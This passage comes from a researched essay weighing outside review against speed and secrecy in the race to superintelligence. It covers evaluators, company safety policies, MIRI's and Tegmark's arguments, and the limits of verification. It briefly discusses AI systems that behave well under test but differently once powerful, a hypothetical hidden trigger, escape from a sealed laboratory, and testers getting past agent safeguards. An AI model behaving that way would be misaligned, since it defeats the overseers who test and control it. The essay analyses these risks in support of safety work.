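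There may also be too few people to do the work. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of AI developers, observed that few outside organisations could carry out rigorous and secure assessments, and that the lack of technical standards led them to use inconsistent methods. The forum's members have an interest in limiting whom they let in, but researchers who study evaluation describe a similar problem. In *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation*, Chen, Rabanser and colleagues write that much remains unclear about what makes an evaluation good. Embedded evaluators would have access to far more records of what AI agents did, but there are too many for people to read. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack used other AI agents to search the records, and acknowledged that this had its own limitations and biases.

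Other critics object more to who invited the evaluators than to how much they see. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the AI industry should police itself, and notes that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* objects that METR gets some of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister Daniela. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. The ties still matter because readers who cannot see the evidence have to rely on the evaluator. They do not show that METR's findings are wrong, however, and its unfavourable review of Anthropic's February risk report is some evidence of independence.

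Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial relationships and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also want standard contracts, so that a company cannot shop around for a lenient auditor. Such rules would help, but no company has to follow them yet.

### The objection that reviewers slow the work and leak

Someone who wants the most careful project to win as quickly as possible will dislike embedded evaluators because they take up the time of the researchers who know the system best. Evaluators also need computing power, and Chen and colleagues report that evaluating some agents on a single test of hacking ability cost tens of thousands of dollars. Brundage and colleagues accept that auditing will always take some resources, and that if only responsible developers submit to it, only they will fall behind.

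Their answer is partly commercial. Customers, governments and insurers may prefer a company that has passed a serious audit, so a careful company could gain something from the delay. This seems plausible for a business that sells AI models every few months. It is much less persuasive for a project that expects to reach superintelligence before the extra sales would matter, and it gives no incentive to a rival that a government pays to win.

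The risk of leaks is harder to estimate. Companies already show secrets to financial auditors, potential buyers and the specialists they pay to attack their computer systems, and most seem to find this tolerable. Six evaluators would also add little to the number of people who could leak secrets from a company with thousands of employees, though they would add much more, proportionally, to a secret project where only a few dozen people know the design.

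Evaluators who work for several developers could also carry secrets between them. METR has now examined the internal workings of both Anthropic and OpenAI. Brundage and colleagues see an advantage in such auditors passing good safety practices from one company to another, but an auditor who remembers a safeguard may also remember the training method it was built for. Using separate teams for competing companies would reduce this risk, but fewer good practices would spread, and the work would require more staff in a field that is already short of them.

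A project can adopt confidential review on its own, without revealing its design to its rival. It still has to wait for the last part of the check. With a lead of four months, the team in the example can wait two months. If it believes the rival is only three weeks behind, even a well-run embedded review will look too slow.

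## The case for speed and secrecy

Supporters of speed and secrecy would tell a team to go ahead without outside review if a careless rival were only three weeks behind. They can accept that reviewers find mistakes. But they argue that a superintelligence built by careful people, even with some mistakes in it, would probably turn out better than one built by careless people, and that the world may get only one of the two.

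### What the argument assumes

The argument has four premises, and a person could accept some of them and reject the others:

- The first superintelligence may decide what follows.
- A less careful rival is close behind.
- Outside review costs time.
- Disclosure invites theft and political interference.

The belief that the first system decides everything comes from the idea of a fast takeoff. In an old forum discussion about whether anyone should build such a system, one participant guessed that the first mover would win because a small head start in self-improvement should lead to an easy victory, even if the improvement took days or weeks instead of minutes. The participant added that every project faces a cut-off after which it is too late to launch, and that a team still checking its work has to allow for the chance that the cut-off is near. A careful winner could presumably stop anyone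 else from launching something dangerous.

The case for speed and secrecy holds only if the rival is both close and less careful. If the rival were five years behind, the team would have time for a six-month review. If the rival were just as careful, the team might lose money and prestige by coming second, but the world would be in no more danger.

Review during training shortens the wait but doesn't remove it, and a careful project already spends resources on its own precautions. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. Outside review would add to this kind of overhead. Legg raises a similar objection, that a team that put safety first would probably not finish first.

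Disclosure is risky because a spy who copies the design erases the team's lead. Politicians who learn of the project could stop it, take it over, or demand changes they do not understand.

### Secrecy as the default

One early statement of the case comes from the forum discussion about supervising the Singularity Institute. A participant was conflicted about whether outsiders should inspect a finished AI before launch. Bugs were a very serious risk, the participant wrote, and the only way to reduce it was to have "lots of qualified people look at it closely." But if the public knew that a powerful AI was nearly finished, groups that did not understand it would meddle. It would also become a major target for spies, some of them working for people who might use what they stole to build an unsafe AI. The participant concluded that "secrecy is the safer choice, and should be the default."

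The participant accepted the main point in favour of review but still opposed it, partly because they also believed that selfish builders were not much of a problem. They argued that everyone wants roughly the same thing from an aligned superintelligence, so a builder who secretly made it favour him would gain little. He would also risk discovery, and the extra instruction might introduce a bug. If that is right, reviewers are useful only for finding mistakes. Anyone who shares Kokotajlo's worry that even good people would abuse so much power has a further reason to want reviewers, and should count secrecy as a greater drawback.

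Another participant agreed about secrecy but asked whether it was still possible, since they were discussing the project in public. This participant expected little opposition as long as governments ignored the idea of self-improving AI, but a political mess if they began to take it seriously. Governments have begun to take it seriously, and by late 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had recommended a "Manhattan Project" for AGI. A company can still hide its methods and schedule, but not the fact that it is trying to build superintelligence.

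### The national version

Leopold Aschenbrenner applied similar reasoning to countries in *Situational Awareness*, an influential manifesto he published in June 2024, soon after OpenAI fired him, allegedly for leaking. He had also written an internal memo criticising the company's security. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) summarises his argument. He thought that growing AI capabilities could well produce superintelligence before the end of the decade. He expected that once frightening demonstrations or accidents had alarmed the national security agencies, proposals that sounded outrageous in 2024 would reach the president's desk, from locking down the AI companies to nationalising the research. Nationalisation would provide a kind of oversight by putting the state in charge, but the officials running the project would also want their country to win.

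In a report for Gladstone AI, which studies the national security risks of AI, Jeremie and Edouard Harris conclude that the Chinese Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated all the leading American AI companies. They spent a year studying how a US government-backed superintelligence project could work, and interviewed over 100 people, including AI researchers, intelligence professionals and former special forces operators.

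They want to secure much more than the finished model. Their plan calls for new data centres with security built in from the start, and for protection against tampering with the chips and other components, many of which come from China or Taiwan. Companies would also have to guard their research methods and defend against spies among their staff. The project would work with counterintelligence operations that disrupt similar projects abroad.

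National security professionals described a scenario to Harris and Harris as a real possibility. In it, an American company gets noticeably close to superintelligence, and China's government sees this and steals what it needs to reproduce the work. It then quietly sabotages the American project and gives the stolen technology to Chinese companies to finish. If the American company had skipped its safety review to beat China, it would then have helped China win.

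The two authors still want the project to have oversight. They propose arrangements like the nuclear chain of command, so that no single person or group could use a superintelligence unchecked, along with democratic accountability and a plan for sharing the economic benefits. They also want the project to assess how well people can control its systems before it decides which capabilities to develop, though they say it must balance this against the need for speed. Even with a chain of command, somebody has to establish that the system will obey orders, and the authors acknowledge that a superintelligence may be impossible to control.

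Readers cannot fully check the report's claims about spying, because many of its sources are anonymous and parts of the text are redacted. The public cases it cites, such as a former Google engineer who stole AI trade secrets for Chinese firms, show that theft happens, but not that every leading company is compromised. The report's warning matters even if that claim is not exactly right, since one successful theft from the leader could be enough.

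If the warning is right, however, it counts against speed, and a project may have to choose between being fast and being secret. The authors write that until the companies are secure, "there is no lead for us to lose." Many of the security measures would take months or years, and moving supply chains out of China would take years. One former OpenAI researcher told them that the company probably accepted weak security because fixing it would mean falling behind, though he said this was only a guess.

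Secrecy also seems to have kept information from the wrong people. Another former researcher told the authors that companies were trying to crack down on technical staff they suspected of talking to the government. The authors think China may at times know more about OpenAI's most advanced work than Washington does, which would repeat the Manhattan Project's failure.

### Keeping democracies ahead

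The heads of AI companies make a milder argument about rival countries. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first." This is one reason he thinks halting AI development would be undesirable as well as infeasible. He also thinks well-made AI will be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously, so a careful developer that dropped out would leave everyone with weaker defences. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day in November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman write that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems.

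Neither company concludes from this that it should hurry in secret. Amodei supports embedded evaluators and wants to slow down at what he calls the most treacherous stretch of the journey. He also wants to protect the lead democracies have by continuing to restrict exports to China. He thinks a country can use its lead to make time for safety work, and that this is better than just extending the lead. This works only if the lead is large enough and American companies don't use it up by racing each other.

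Amodei also says that Anthropic's strategy, which he calls a "Race to the Top", is to show that responsible practices are possible and make competitors want to copy them, not to rush to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. When someone joins Anthropic because of one of these practices, he asks them to explain this to the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few such conversations, the other companies become much more interested in the practice. This can work only for practices that outsiders know about, so a secret project would lose most of this influence.

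### Competitor clauses in company policy

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it to pausing development if its safeguards fell short of what its models' capabilities required. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call the version that replaced it the policy's most significant update yet. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace." It adds that responsible developers would lose their ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead," as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

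The new policy still promises delays, but they depend on what competitors are doing. The promises apply to "highly capable" models, a term that covers models that could dramatically speed up AI research. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead." If Anthropic instead has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it will delay until its own protections match or exceed theirs.

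These promises do not cover the team in the opening example. Its rival is close, so the team has no clear lead, and the rival is careless, so the team has no high standard to match. This is when supporters of speed most want to go ahead, and Anthropic has not promised to wait. The company also admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

Anthropic has revised the policy several times since. In April it added that the commitments do not stop it from being cautious in other circumstances, and that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases they do not cover. It described its April changes as mostly clarifications. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, kept the same wording about a significant lead. The company now plans a separate policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according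 to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

People disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. In a forum post called *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, someone who had pushed for the change accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause, but points out that it could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. A commenter on another copy of the post objected that the old policy clearly read as unconditional, and that making the promise conditional was a "massive" change. The commenter seems right about the effect. Anthropic had to change the policy publicly to get out of the old promise, whereas the new one stops applying if Anthropic no longer believes that it is well ahead.

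OpenAI had added a competitor clause earlier, when it updated its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. The framework sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities. At the "High" threshold, OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risks before it deploys a model, and at the "Critical" threshold it also needs safeguards during development. Under the clause, OpenAI "may adjust" these requirements if another developer releases "a high-risk system without comparable safeguards." It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective."

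OpenAI's clause is usefully narrower than Anthropic's. It applies only if a rival releases something, which outsiders can see, whereas Anthropic's depends on what Anthropic believes about its lead, which only Anthropic knows. OpenAI also promises to tell the public when it makes an adjustment. But a group of its own leaders oversees the framework and recommends safeguards, and the clause does not require an outsider to confirm that the change is safe.

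The clause may not last, since OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, still linked to the April 2025 announcement as the company's current framework.

Both companies have recently been more cautious than these clauses require. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, and says this put it at a real competitive disadvantage. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models. Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation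 that this delay was primarily to improve the security of the model's weights and "the quality of its alignment." But these decisions were voluntary, and either company could decide differently if it thought a rival was about to overtake it.

### How well the premises hold up

Keeping spies out of a project also keeps out people who might have found its mistakes, and this can happen even inside a company. Anthropic used to promise to share its complete risk reports with all staff who had regular clearance. Since July it has had to share them with at least 200 employees, while the rest of those staff see versions with minimal redactions. Anthropic explains that the company is growing and that some information relevant to the risk is too sensitive to circulate widely. The change is a sensible precaution against theft, but it means fewer employees could notice that a withheld detail undermines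 the company's conclusion.

Defenders of secrecy can reply that a few well-chosen people are enough. If so, some of them could come from outside. The forum participant assumed that if many people inspected an AI, the public would find out about it, but confidential review avoids that. The fear of politicians is harder to assess because people on this side of the debate disagree about it. The forum participant wanted to keep governments from meddling, while Harris and Harris want the government to be much more involved.

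The claim that the rival is less careful has a different weakness, since every team can make it. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports OpenAI's statement that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. Two teams in that position could each skip review because of the other, even if both would have preferred to wait. Mowshowitz similarly objects that Anthropic, by racing to superintelligence in order to lead on safety, induces others to race. He also thinks Anthropic's safety standards are still woefully inadequate.

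Amodei replies that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Sacrifices like these are better evidence than a company's opinion of itself, but outsiders have to know about them. A team that works in complete secrecy therefore gives its rivals no reason to believe that it is the careful one.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the decision depends on these beliefs. Suppose a team thinks its design has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, that review would cut this to 10%, and that the chance is 60% if the rival launches first. Waiting for review then carries a 10% risk if the team keeps its lead and a 60% risk if it doesn't, so waiting is safer than launching now only if the chance of losing the lead is below 20%. The table repeats the calculation for other beliefs, also with invented numbers.

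| Risk from the team's unreviewed design | Risk from the rival's design | Waiting is better if the chance of losing the lead is below |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 20% |
| 20% | 40% | 33% |
| 40% | 60% | 50% |
| 20% | 20% | 100% |

A team that underrates its own risk, or exaggerates its rival's, will therefore sometimes launch when it should have waited. But the calculation also supports the defenders of speed and secrecy if the rival really is much worse and about to win, because review can then make a catastrophe more likely. Whether real leads are that short is an empirical question.

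Whether the first superintelligence decides everything depends on the speed of takeoff. If takeoff is slower, several companies may have similar systems at about the same time, and a few weeks' lead will matter less. In the old forum discussion, the participant who expected the first mover to win also thought it would be a strange coincidence if two projects finished in the same week. If projects finish far apart, a short review will rarely let a rival overtake the leader. So the case for haste holds only if takeoff is fast enough for weeks to be decisive and the rival is only weeks behind.

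People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that Altman and Brockman reject the idea of a race with a "sole winner". This describes the kind of industry they want, but it does not show that a fast takeoff would leave room for several winners. A defender of speed and secrecy could also argue that the first project's lead would matter even if it did not take control of the world, because it might only need time to find and fix weaknesses that a hostile AI would exploit.

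Even that more modest plan needs an aligned AI. Nesov made this point against Legg, and Harris and Harris accept a version of it. They want the United States to develop AI that could hold off its adversaries, but they warn that such AI is useless if it behaves unpredictably. They say it would be far worse than the cost of their plan if America could not control its own superintelligence, or if China built one first.

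Defenders of haste on the forum answered that nobody can be completely certain that a design is safe. A team that waited for certainty would wait forever, and meanwhile the skill and effort needed to build a dangerous AI would keep falling. This is a good reply to anyone who demands proof, but it is less helpful to a team that skipped a review it could have had, because that team may not know whether its design is probably safe or probably fatal.

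## The case against running an unverified design

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares would tell that team that its design is almost certainly fatal. The two are at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, and wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Isn’t it smarter to rush ahead*, a page on the book's website, they argue that a builder's good intentions make no difference to how a superintelligence turns out, so a team that launched early to stop a careless rival would cause the same disaster a few weeks sooner.

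### Why it would not matter who wins

The argument starts from the claim that developers currently train AI systems without understanding what goes on inside them, and that this training does not reliably produce the goals they intend. Engineers usually solve problems like this by trial and error, but a superintelligence could prevent anyone from correcting the first serious error.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI developers unfavourably with the operators of the Chernobyl reactor, who at least had a well-understood machine and safety manuals, even though they neglected the manuals. Nobody knows enough to write such a manual for AI. Good intentions are therefore not enough to make a superintelligence good: "The AI's preferences aren't sneezed onto it by whoever's standing closest."

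In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky allows that people might solve alignment if they had a hundred years, but he worries about the first attempt to align a superintelligence. He suspects that alignment has simple, robust solutions that whoever builds the first superintelligence will not know yet. His example is the sigmoid, a fragile mathematical function that most neural networks used for decades. Researchers then found that a much simpler function, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, worked far better.

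The claim that a lead is worth nothing follows from this only if careful and careless teams fail at nearly the same rate. The table shows how much the claim depends on that premise, using invented numbers and assuming that nothing terrible happens if nobody launches. Under that assumption, refusing to launch is safer than launching if the chance that the rival launches anyway is less than the team's own risk divided by the rival's.

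| Risk from the team's design | Risk from the rival's design | Refusing is safer if the chance that the rival launches anyway is below |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 33% |
| 50% | 60% | 83% |
| 95% | 99% | 96% |
| 20% | 20% | 100% |

Yudkowsky and Soares's view is close to the third row. In the last row the two designs are equally risky, so the team gains no safety by launching first. A government might still want to win the race, because there would be an 80% chance that somebody got a working superintelligence. If both designs were 99% likely to fail, the winner would almost certainly not get one.

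*Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent* states the premise most directly, saying that no team using anything like modern methods could avoid a catastrophe. It adds that today's companies would fumble the job even if success were possible. As evidence, it says that Anthropic, which many people consider a leader on safety, changes its voluntary commitments at the last minute when it cannot meet them. This is a fair criticism of Anthropic, but it does not show that a more careful company would fail just as often.

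### One researcher's mistake

In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky recalls realising in late 2002 that his AI proposals from 1997 would have been disastrous, so far as they made sense at all. He had no code ready to run, so he had not come close to destroying anything. But he had argued carefully for going ahead at full speed, and had even argued for tolerating the risk of a fundamental mistake. Those arguments would not have prevented a disaster if he had been able to build what he proposed.

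He thought AI researchers found it much easier to imagine being beaten than causing a catastrophe. They could picture the headlines about someone else's success, and those with companies knew they could run out of money. They also lost status if they admitted that they were not ready to write code. A researcher who says that a rival will get there first may therefore be comparing a vivid fear with one that does not feel real.

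Yudkowsky concluded that he should have refused to proceed until he positively knew his design was safe. Having the best available project would not have been enough, because "I was not being graded on a curve." The lack of proof that a plan will fail is also not a good reason to try it. He compared people who reason this way to someone who asks how you can be so sure they won't win the lottery.

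One reader asked how much these failures had affected Yudkowsky's confidence in his current thinking. He replied that they had drastically raised the standard an AI idea had to meet before he would rely on it, and had so far kept him from writing code. The question was still reasonable, because someone who was wrongly confident of success could also be wrongly confident of doom. But a team that wrongly refuses to launch can change its mind later if no rival has launched, and it may not get another chance if it wrongly launches.

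### What a winner would win

Max Tegmark, a physicist who leads an AI safety research group at MIT, makes a similar argument about countries. He criticizes the "entente" strategy, which Amodei set out in an essay. Under this strategy, a coalition of democracies would build powerful AI quickly, keep chips from its adversaries, use AI to gain military superiority, and share the benefits with countries that supported it. In *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark (2024) expects China to respond by racing as well, and both sides to cut corners on safety.

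Tegmark calls the race to AGI a "suicide race" because, unlike in an arms race, both sides lose if either one finishes. He thinks developers are closer to building AGI than to controlling it. He writes that most alignment work trains models not to say bad things rather than not to want bad things. He also expected the first AGI to combine a language model with memory, databases and other tools, and thought researchers had barely begun to work out how to align such a hybrid.

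Tegmark anticipates that companies may claim to have an alignment plan they cannot show competitors. He says they would be lying, because a company that lost the race would be much better off if the winner's AGI were aligned, and so has reason to share a real plan. But a company might still keep a real plan secret if sharing it would reveal how to build the system.

In *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen asks what happens if the winner does keep control. Branwen supposes that the United States gets AGI a year or two before China. China would then know that AGI was possible and could copy or steal much of the method. The United States might use its lead to hack Chinese AI programs, seek a UN ban backed by air strikes, or share the technology to buy China off. Or it might just enjoy fast economic growth until China caught up. Branwen suspects that governments would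 avoid the drastic choices, and wants supporters of racing to say which course they expect and why.

Branwen thinks the leaders of the Manhattan Project should have asked this once it was obvious that neither Germany nor Japan had a serious rival project. By building the bomb, the United States made sure that the Soviet Union would want one. The mathematician John von Neumann wanted to attack Moscow at once, which could in theory have preserved the American monopoly, but that was never going to happen.

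Yudkowsky, Soares and Tegmark claim that the design would fail, while Branwen claims that winning the race would not end the competition. These objections are separate, so a project would need both an aligned design and an answer to Branwen's concern that its lead could disappear.

Supporters of the entente plan to isolate their adversaries after the victory until those countries prefer a share of the benefits to further competition. Branwen doubts whether governments would carry out such a plan. A hard takeoff might also put the winner too far ahead within a year for anyone to catch up. But the winner would then depend on a superintelligence it had almost no time to check, which makes the alignment problem worse.

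### Why reviewers might not be able to say yes

Soares doubts that outside review could establish whether the pessimists are right about a particular design. In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, he writes that people once tried to develop a theory of how minds work, but that modern AI engineering mostly consists of training enormous networks. Without a mature science, he argues, no bureaucracy can reliably tell a real solution from a fake one. Reviewers could still reject a design for particular flaws, but they could not certify that it was safe, because they would not know everything that could go wrong. Adding reviewers would not help if they all lacked the same knowledge.

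A commenter on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* raised a related worry about Yudkowsky's own work, asking whether he would have experts check it, who they could be if he was ahead of everyone else, and how he would know they were not yes-men.

A commenter on Soares's essay objected that its argument was like saying aerodynamics stopped being a science when people started building planes. Another replied that the Wright brothers understood flight much better than anyone understands large language models. Early aviators could also learn from crashes that killed only a few people, which seems the more important difference.

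Some people would respond to uncertainty by building and testing the system in a sealed laboratory. One of Tegmark's commenters pointed out that they might race even if they never expected to release the system safely, because they would want to know what a rival could soon have. Telling them the system was dangerous would make them spend more, unless they also believed it could escape the laboratory.

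Another limitation of laboratory tests is that a superintelligence might behave well under test and differently once it had real power. Steven Adler's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares this to landing on Mars. Engineers can only approximate the conditions until the spacecraft enters the atmosphere, and the Mars Polar Lander seems to have crashed because they had not anticipated everything.

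Soares probably underrates what reviewers can do with today's models. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* argues that much alignment research looks like normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. Conceptual work is harder to judge because reviewers can do little except think about it. Whether a result from today's models will hold for a superintelligence is an important question, and partly a conceptual one. According to *PSA: Almost nobody is directly working on superintelligent alignment*, many researchers instead try to align current or next-generation models, hoping those models will help align later ones.

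### What they want instead

In *Resources for Chapter 13*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue for a long global ban on advanced AI development. They would ban research too, because further breakthroughs might make it effectively impossible to stop people from building a superintelligence. They reject waiting for clearer evidence, since nobody knows where the critical thresholds are. They acknowledge that monitoring cannot last forever. One possible long-term solution is to make humans smarter, which could help them solve alignment.

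Yudkowsky and Soares don't think more care would be enough with current methods. The AI Futures Project's Plan A, by contrast, would still have "multiple companies across multiple countries scaling slowly and safely," as Axios quotes it.

Tegmark would let companies keep developing "tool AI", which he defines as controllable AI that helps people accomplish specific goals, such as medical research systems and self-driving cars. Companies could sell any tool that met national safety standards, but they would need a numerical safety guarantee before releasing AGI. He notes that regulators already expect a jet engine to have less than a 0.0001% chance of failing per hour. For potentially uncontrollable AGI, he would apply the standards to development as well as release.

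Tegmark told one commenter that companies would have to show that their products met the standard, as drug companies do. The commenter then objected that Tegmark had defined "tool AI" as controllable, which made it just another name for safe AI. If the commenter is right, the proposal is mainly a rule about who must supply the evidence. It leaves open how regulators should judge a general-purpose assistant, which could be very useful but might also help somebody build AGI.

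### Whether care makes a difference

Few people who study AI risk are as pessimistic as MIRI. *Seth Herd's Shortform* puts MIRI's estimate of doom at about 99% and observes that almost everyone else disagrees. *How hard a problem is alignment?* compares alignment with earlier engineering projects and concludes that it is probably easier than the Apollo program. It guesses that the work is 10–20% done, though not on track to finish in time. All of these estimates, including MIRI's, are personal judgements.

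Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky told Robert Wiblin in an interview that companies can get very large safety benefits with little burden if they choose their measures well, and that competitors will adopt measures that are easy enough to implement. If so, the careful team's design might be much safer than its rival's. Aschenbrenner writes in *The Free World Must Prevail* that every month of lead will matter for safety, and that a tight race is the most dangerous situation.

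The pessimists answer that a lead of months is too short to solve the safety problems. Aaron Scher, who has proposed a treaty to stop the development of superintelligence, objects in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that some plans for racing China leave only a couple of months to solve them all.

Yudkowsky and Soares's level of confidence in their premise is hard to justify, but much of their advice holds without it. A sympathetic *Book Review* changes their conclusion to "everyone (probably) dies" and still finds it highly unwise to build superintelligence under current conditions. That does not settle what to do about a rival who will build it anyway. If the team's design had a 60% chance of causing a catastrophe and the rival's had a 90% chance, refusing would be safer only if the rival was less than 67% likely to go ahead.

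### If only one project stops

Karnofsky thinks progress would slow only slightly if everyone concerned about AI risk left the field. *March to Stop Superintelligence*, Yudkowsky and Soares's campaign page, says it is not useful for only one country to ban advances in AI.

One hope is that rivals can be persuaded that winning would kill them too. *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?* concedes that a reckless government might proceed if it saw a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. But it argues that the real odds are far worse, and that governments that understood this would want a treaty, enforced by military action if necessary. Miotti (2026) likewise argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity.

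Tegmark thinks governments would restrict AGI even without a treaty. He argues that an uncontrollable AGI would take power from both the Chinese Communist Party and the US government, so each should forbid its own companies to build one. But several commenters replied that a government could believe the risk was substantial and still race if it was sure the other would. Its choice would also depend on how much it feared living under the other's AGI. Tegmark's argument is most persuasive to leaders who already think AGI would almost certainly escape control.

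In 2008, Yudkowsky hoped that anyone capable of building a dangerous AI might notice the danger and slow down, because he thought there was a limit to how clever someone could be and still go ahead. A commenter objected that intelligent people sometimes accept large risks to others, as oil executives do, and that institutions can push decent people into acting against their values. The commenter seems to have been right, since the heads of the leading AI companies acknowledge the danger and continue.

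A company that stopped might still influence the others. *A frontier AI company should shut down* notes that at least three companies have said roughly that they might prefer to slow down, but others would carry on recklessly. If one of them stopped, it would show that coordination might be possible. The essay admits that the others probably would not slow down, but considers stopping a better bet than racing while doing some safety research.

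### The costs of waiting

A long ban could also fail. A commenter on *New report*, a post about an international agreement on superintelligence, summarises the worry that countries or companies might suddenly pull out over 30 years. The number of parties to negotiate with may also grow. One of Tegmark's critics expects better algorithms and cheaper hardware to bring AGI within reach of small data centres and eventually home computers, perhaps within ten years. Governments would then have to watch more and more machines. The research ban that Yudkowsky and Soares propose is meant to slow this down, but it would require control over what scientists study as well as what companies build.

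Another commenter suggested that some supporters of the entente fear permanent authoritarian rule more than losing control of AI. Tegmark replied that even they should not build AGI without a convincing plan to control it. Both sides could keep improving tools they control and deterring each other as they do now. He also thinks such tools could deliver most of what people want from AI, which would make it worth waiting another couple of decades for AGI.

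Yudkowsky and Soares are somewhat encouraged that governments have managed nuclear weapons for over eighty years without a large-scale nuclear war. They think another eighty years before superintelligence might be enough. If a ban collapsed after ten years, more projects might be able to build a superintelligence, but researchers would also have had ten more years to work on alignment.

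## What reviewers find and what they miss

All four answers depend partly on how good reviewers are. The team in the opening example takes a large gamble by skipping outside review if reviewers would usually catch a fatal flaw, but it risks its lead for very little by waiting if they would usually miss it. In the invented figures used earlier, the team's design carried a 20% risk and the rival's a 60% risk, so a review that halved the team's risk was worth waiting for if the chance of losing the lead was below 20%. If review removed only a tenth of the team's risk, that chance would have to be below about 5%.

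Nobody can measure how much review would reduce the risk from a superintelligence, because none exists. But outsiders have examined enough of today's AI systems to show which kinds of fault reviewers tend to find.

### Four things called verification

People use "verification" for at least four activities, and a project could do well in one and badly in another.

| Activity | What a good result establishes | What could still be wrong |
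|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof | A mathematical description of the system has a certain property in every case | The description may not match the real system, or may leave out the danger |
| Testing | The system behaved acceptably in the situations that testers tried | It may behave differently in other situations, or when nobody is testing it |
| Safety case | The conclusion follows from the evidence | The evidence may be false or incomplete |
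| Audit of working practices | Staff follow their procedures and respond to warnings | Careful staff may build something dangerous that gives no warning |

Reviewers can check whether the evidence in a safety case is strong enough to support its conclusion, as well as whether it is accurate. METR criticized Anthropic's February risk report for drawing a conclusion that the company's staff survey, even if accurate, was too weak to support.

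Reviewers usually learn more from bad results than from good ones. One failed test shows that a system has a fault, but a thousand passes don't show what it would do in the next situation. This fits Soares's view that reviewers could reject a design for particular flaws but could not certify it. A proof appears to avoid this problem because it covers every case.

### What a proof would cover

In an old forum discussion about the Singularity Institute, one participant wanted extreme precautions, including proof that the design was safe, before anyone launched a powerful AI. Another replied that nobody had proved the first aeroplane or space rocket safe, and that neither was safe. This critic added that when cryptographers speak of "provable security", they mean only that "you can prove something relating to security in a particular model."

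A model in this sense is a simplified mathematical description, such as one in which an attacker sees encrypted messages and nothing else. In 2005 the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein recovered a secret key from a server by timing its replies. The server was using AES, a cipher that now protects much of the world's internet traffic. Because the mathematical description of the cipher did not include timing, his attack did not contradict anything cryptographers had shown about it.

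The supporter of proof, who programmed for a living, answered that the critic was too pessimistic. Software tools could already help people prove things about an entire program, and programmers mostly skipped this because it was expensive. That is a good reply for ordinary software, where somebody can write down exactly what the program should do, but it is much less convincing for current AI systems. Their behaviour comes from billions of numbers that no programmer wrote, and nobody has the mathematical definition of "pursues the goals its developers intend" that a proof would need. The supporter eventually accepted that a project might drop the proof and keep the other precautions.

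In a related exchange, somebody imagined an AI that was friendly unless it became almost certain of an absurd conspiracy theory, and then it would destroy humanity. It would probably act just like a friendly AI, so testers who only watched its behaviour would have almost no chance of finding the fault. Anyone who could read the rule would see the fault at once, but reviewers cannot yet read modern AI systems this way, so they rely on tests, safety cases and audits.

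### Faults that testers have found

Outside testers regularly find security flaws that developers have missed. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), experts at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two new vulnerabilities that year in the released version of OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on a user's behalf. They first thought the product's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, and a shorter review might have recorded both as harmless. After more work, they combined the flaws with a different kind of attack, and the combined attack succeeded about half the time.

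The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found vulnerabilities in every system it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Safeguards did improve, however. For some kinds of harmful request, expert testers needed 40 times as much effort to get past one model's safeguards as those of a model released six months earlier.

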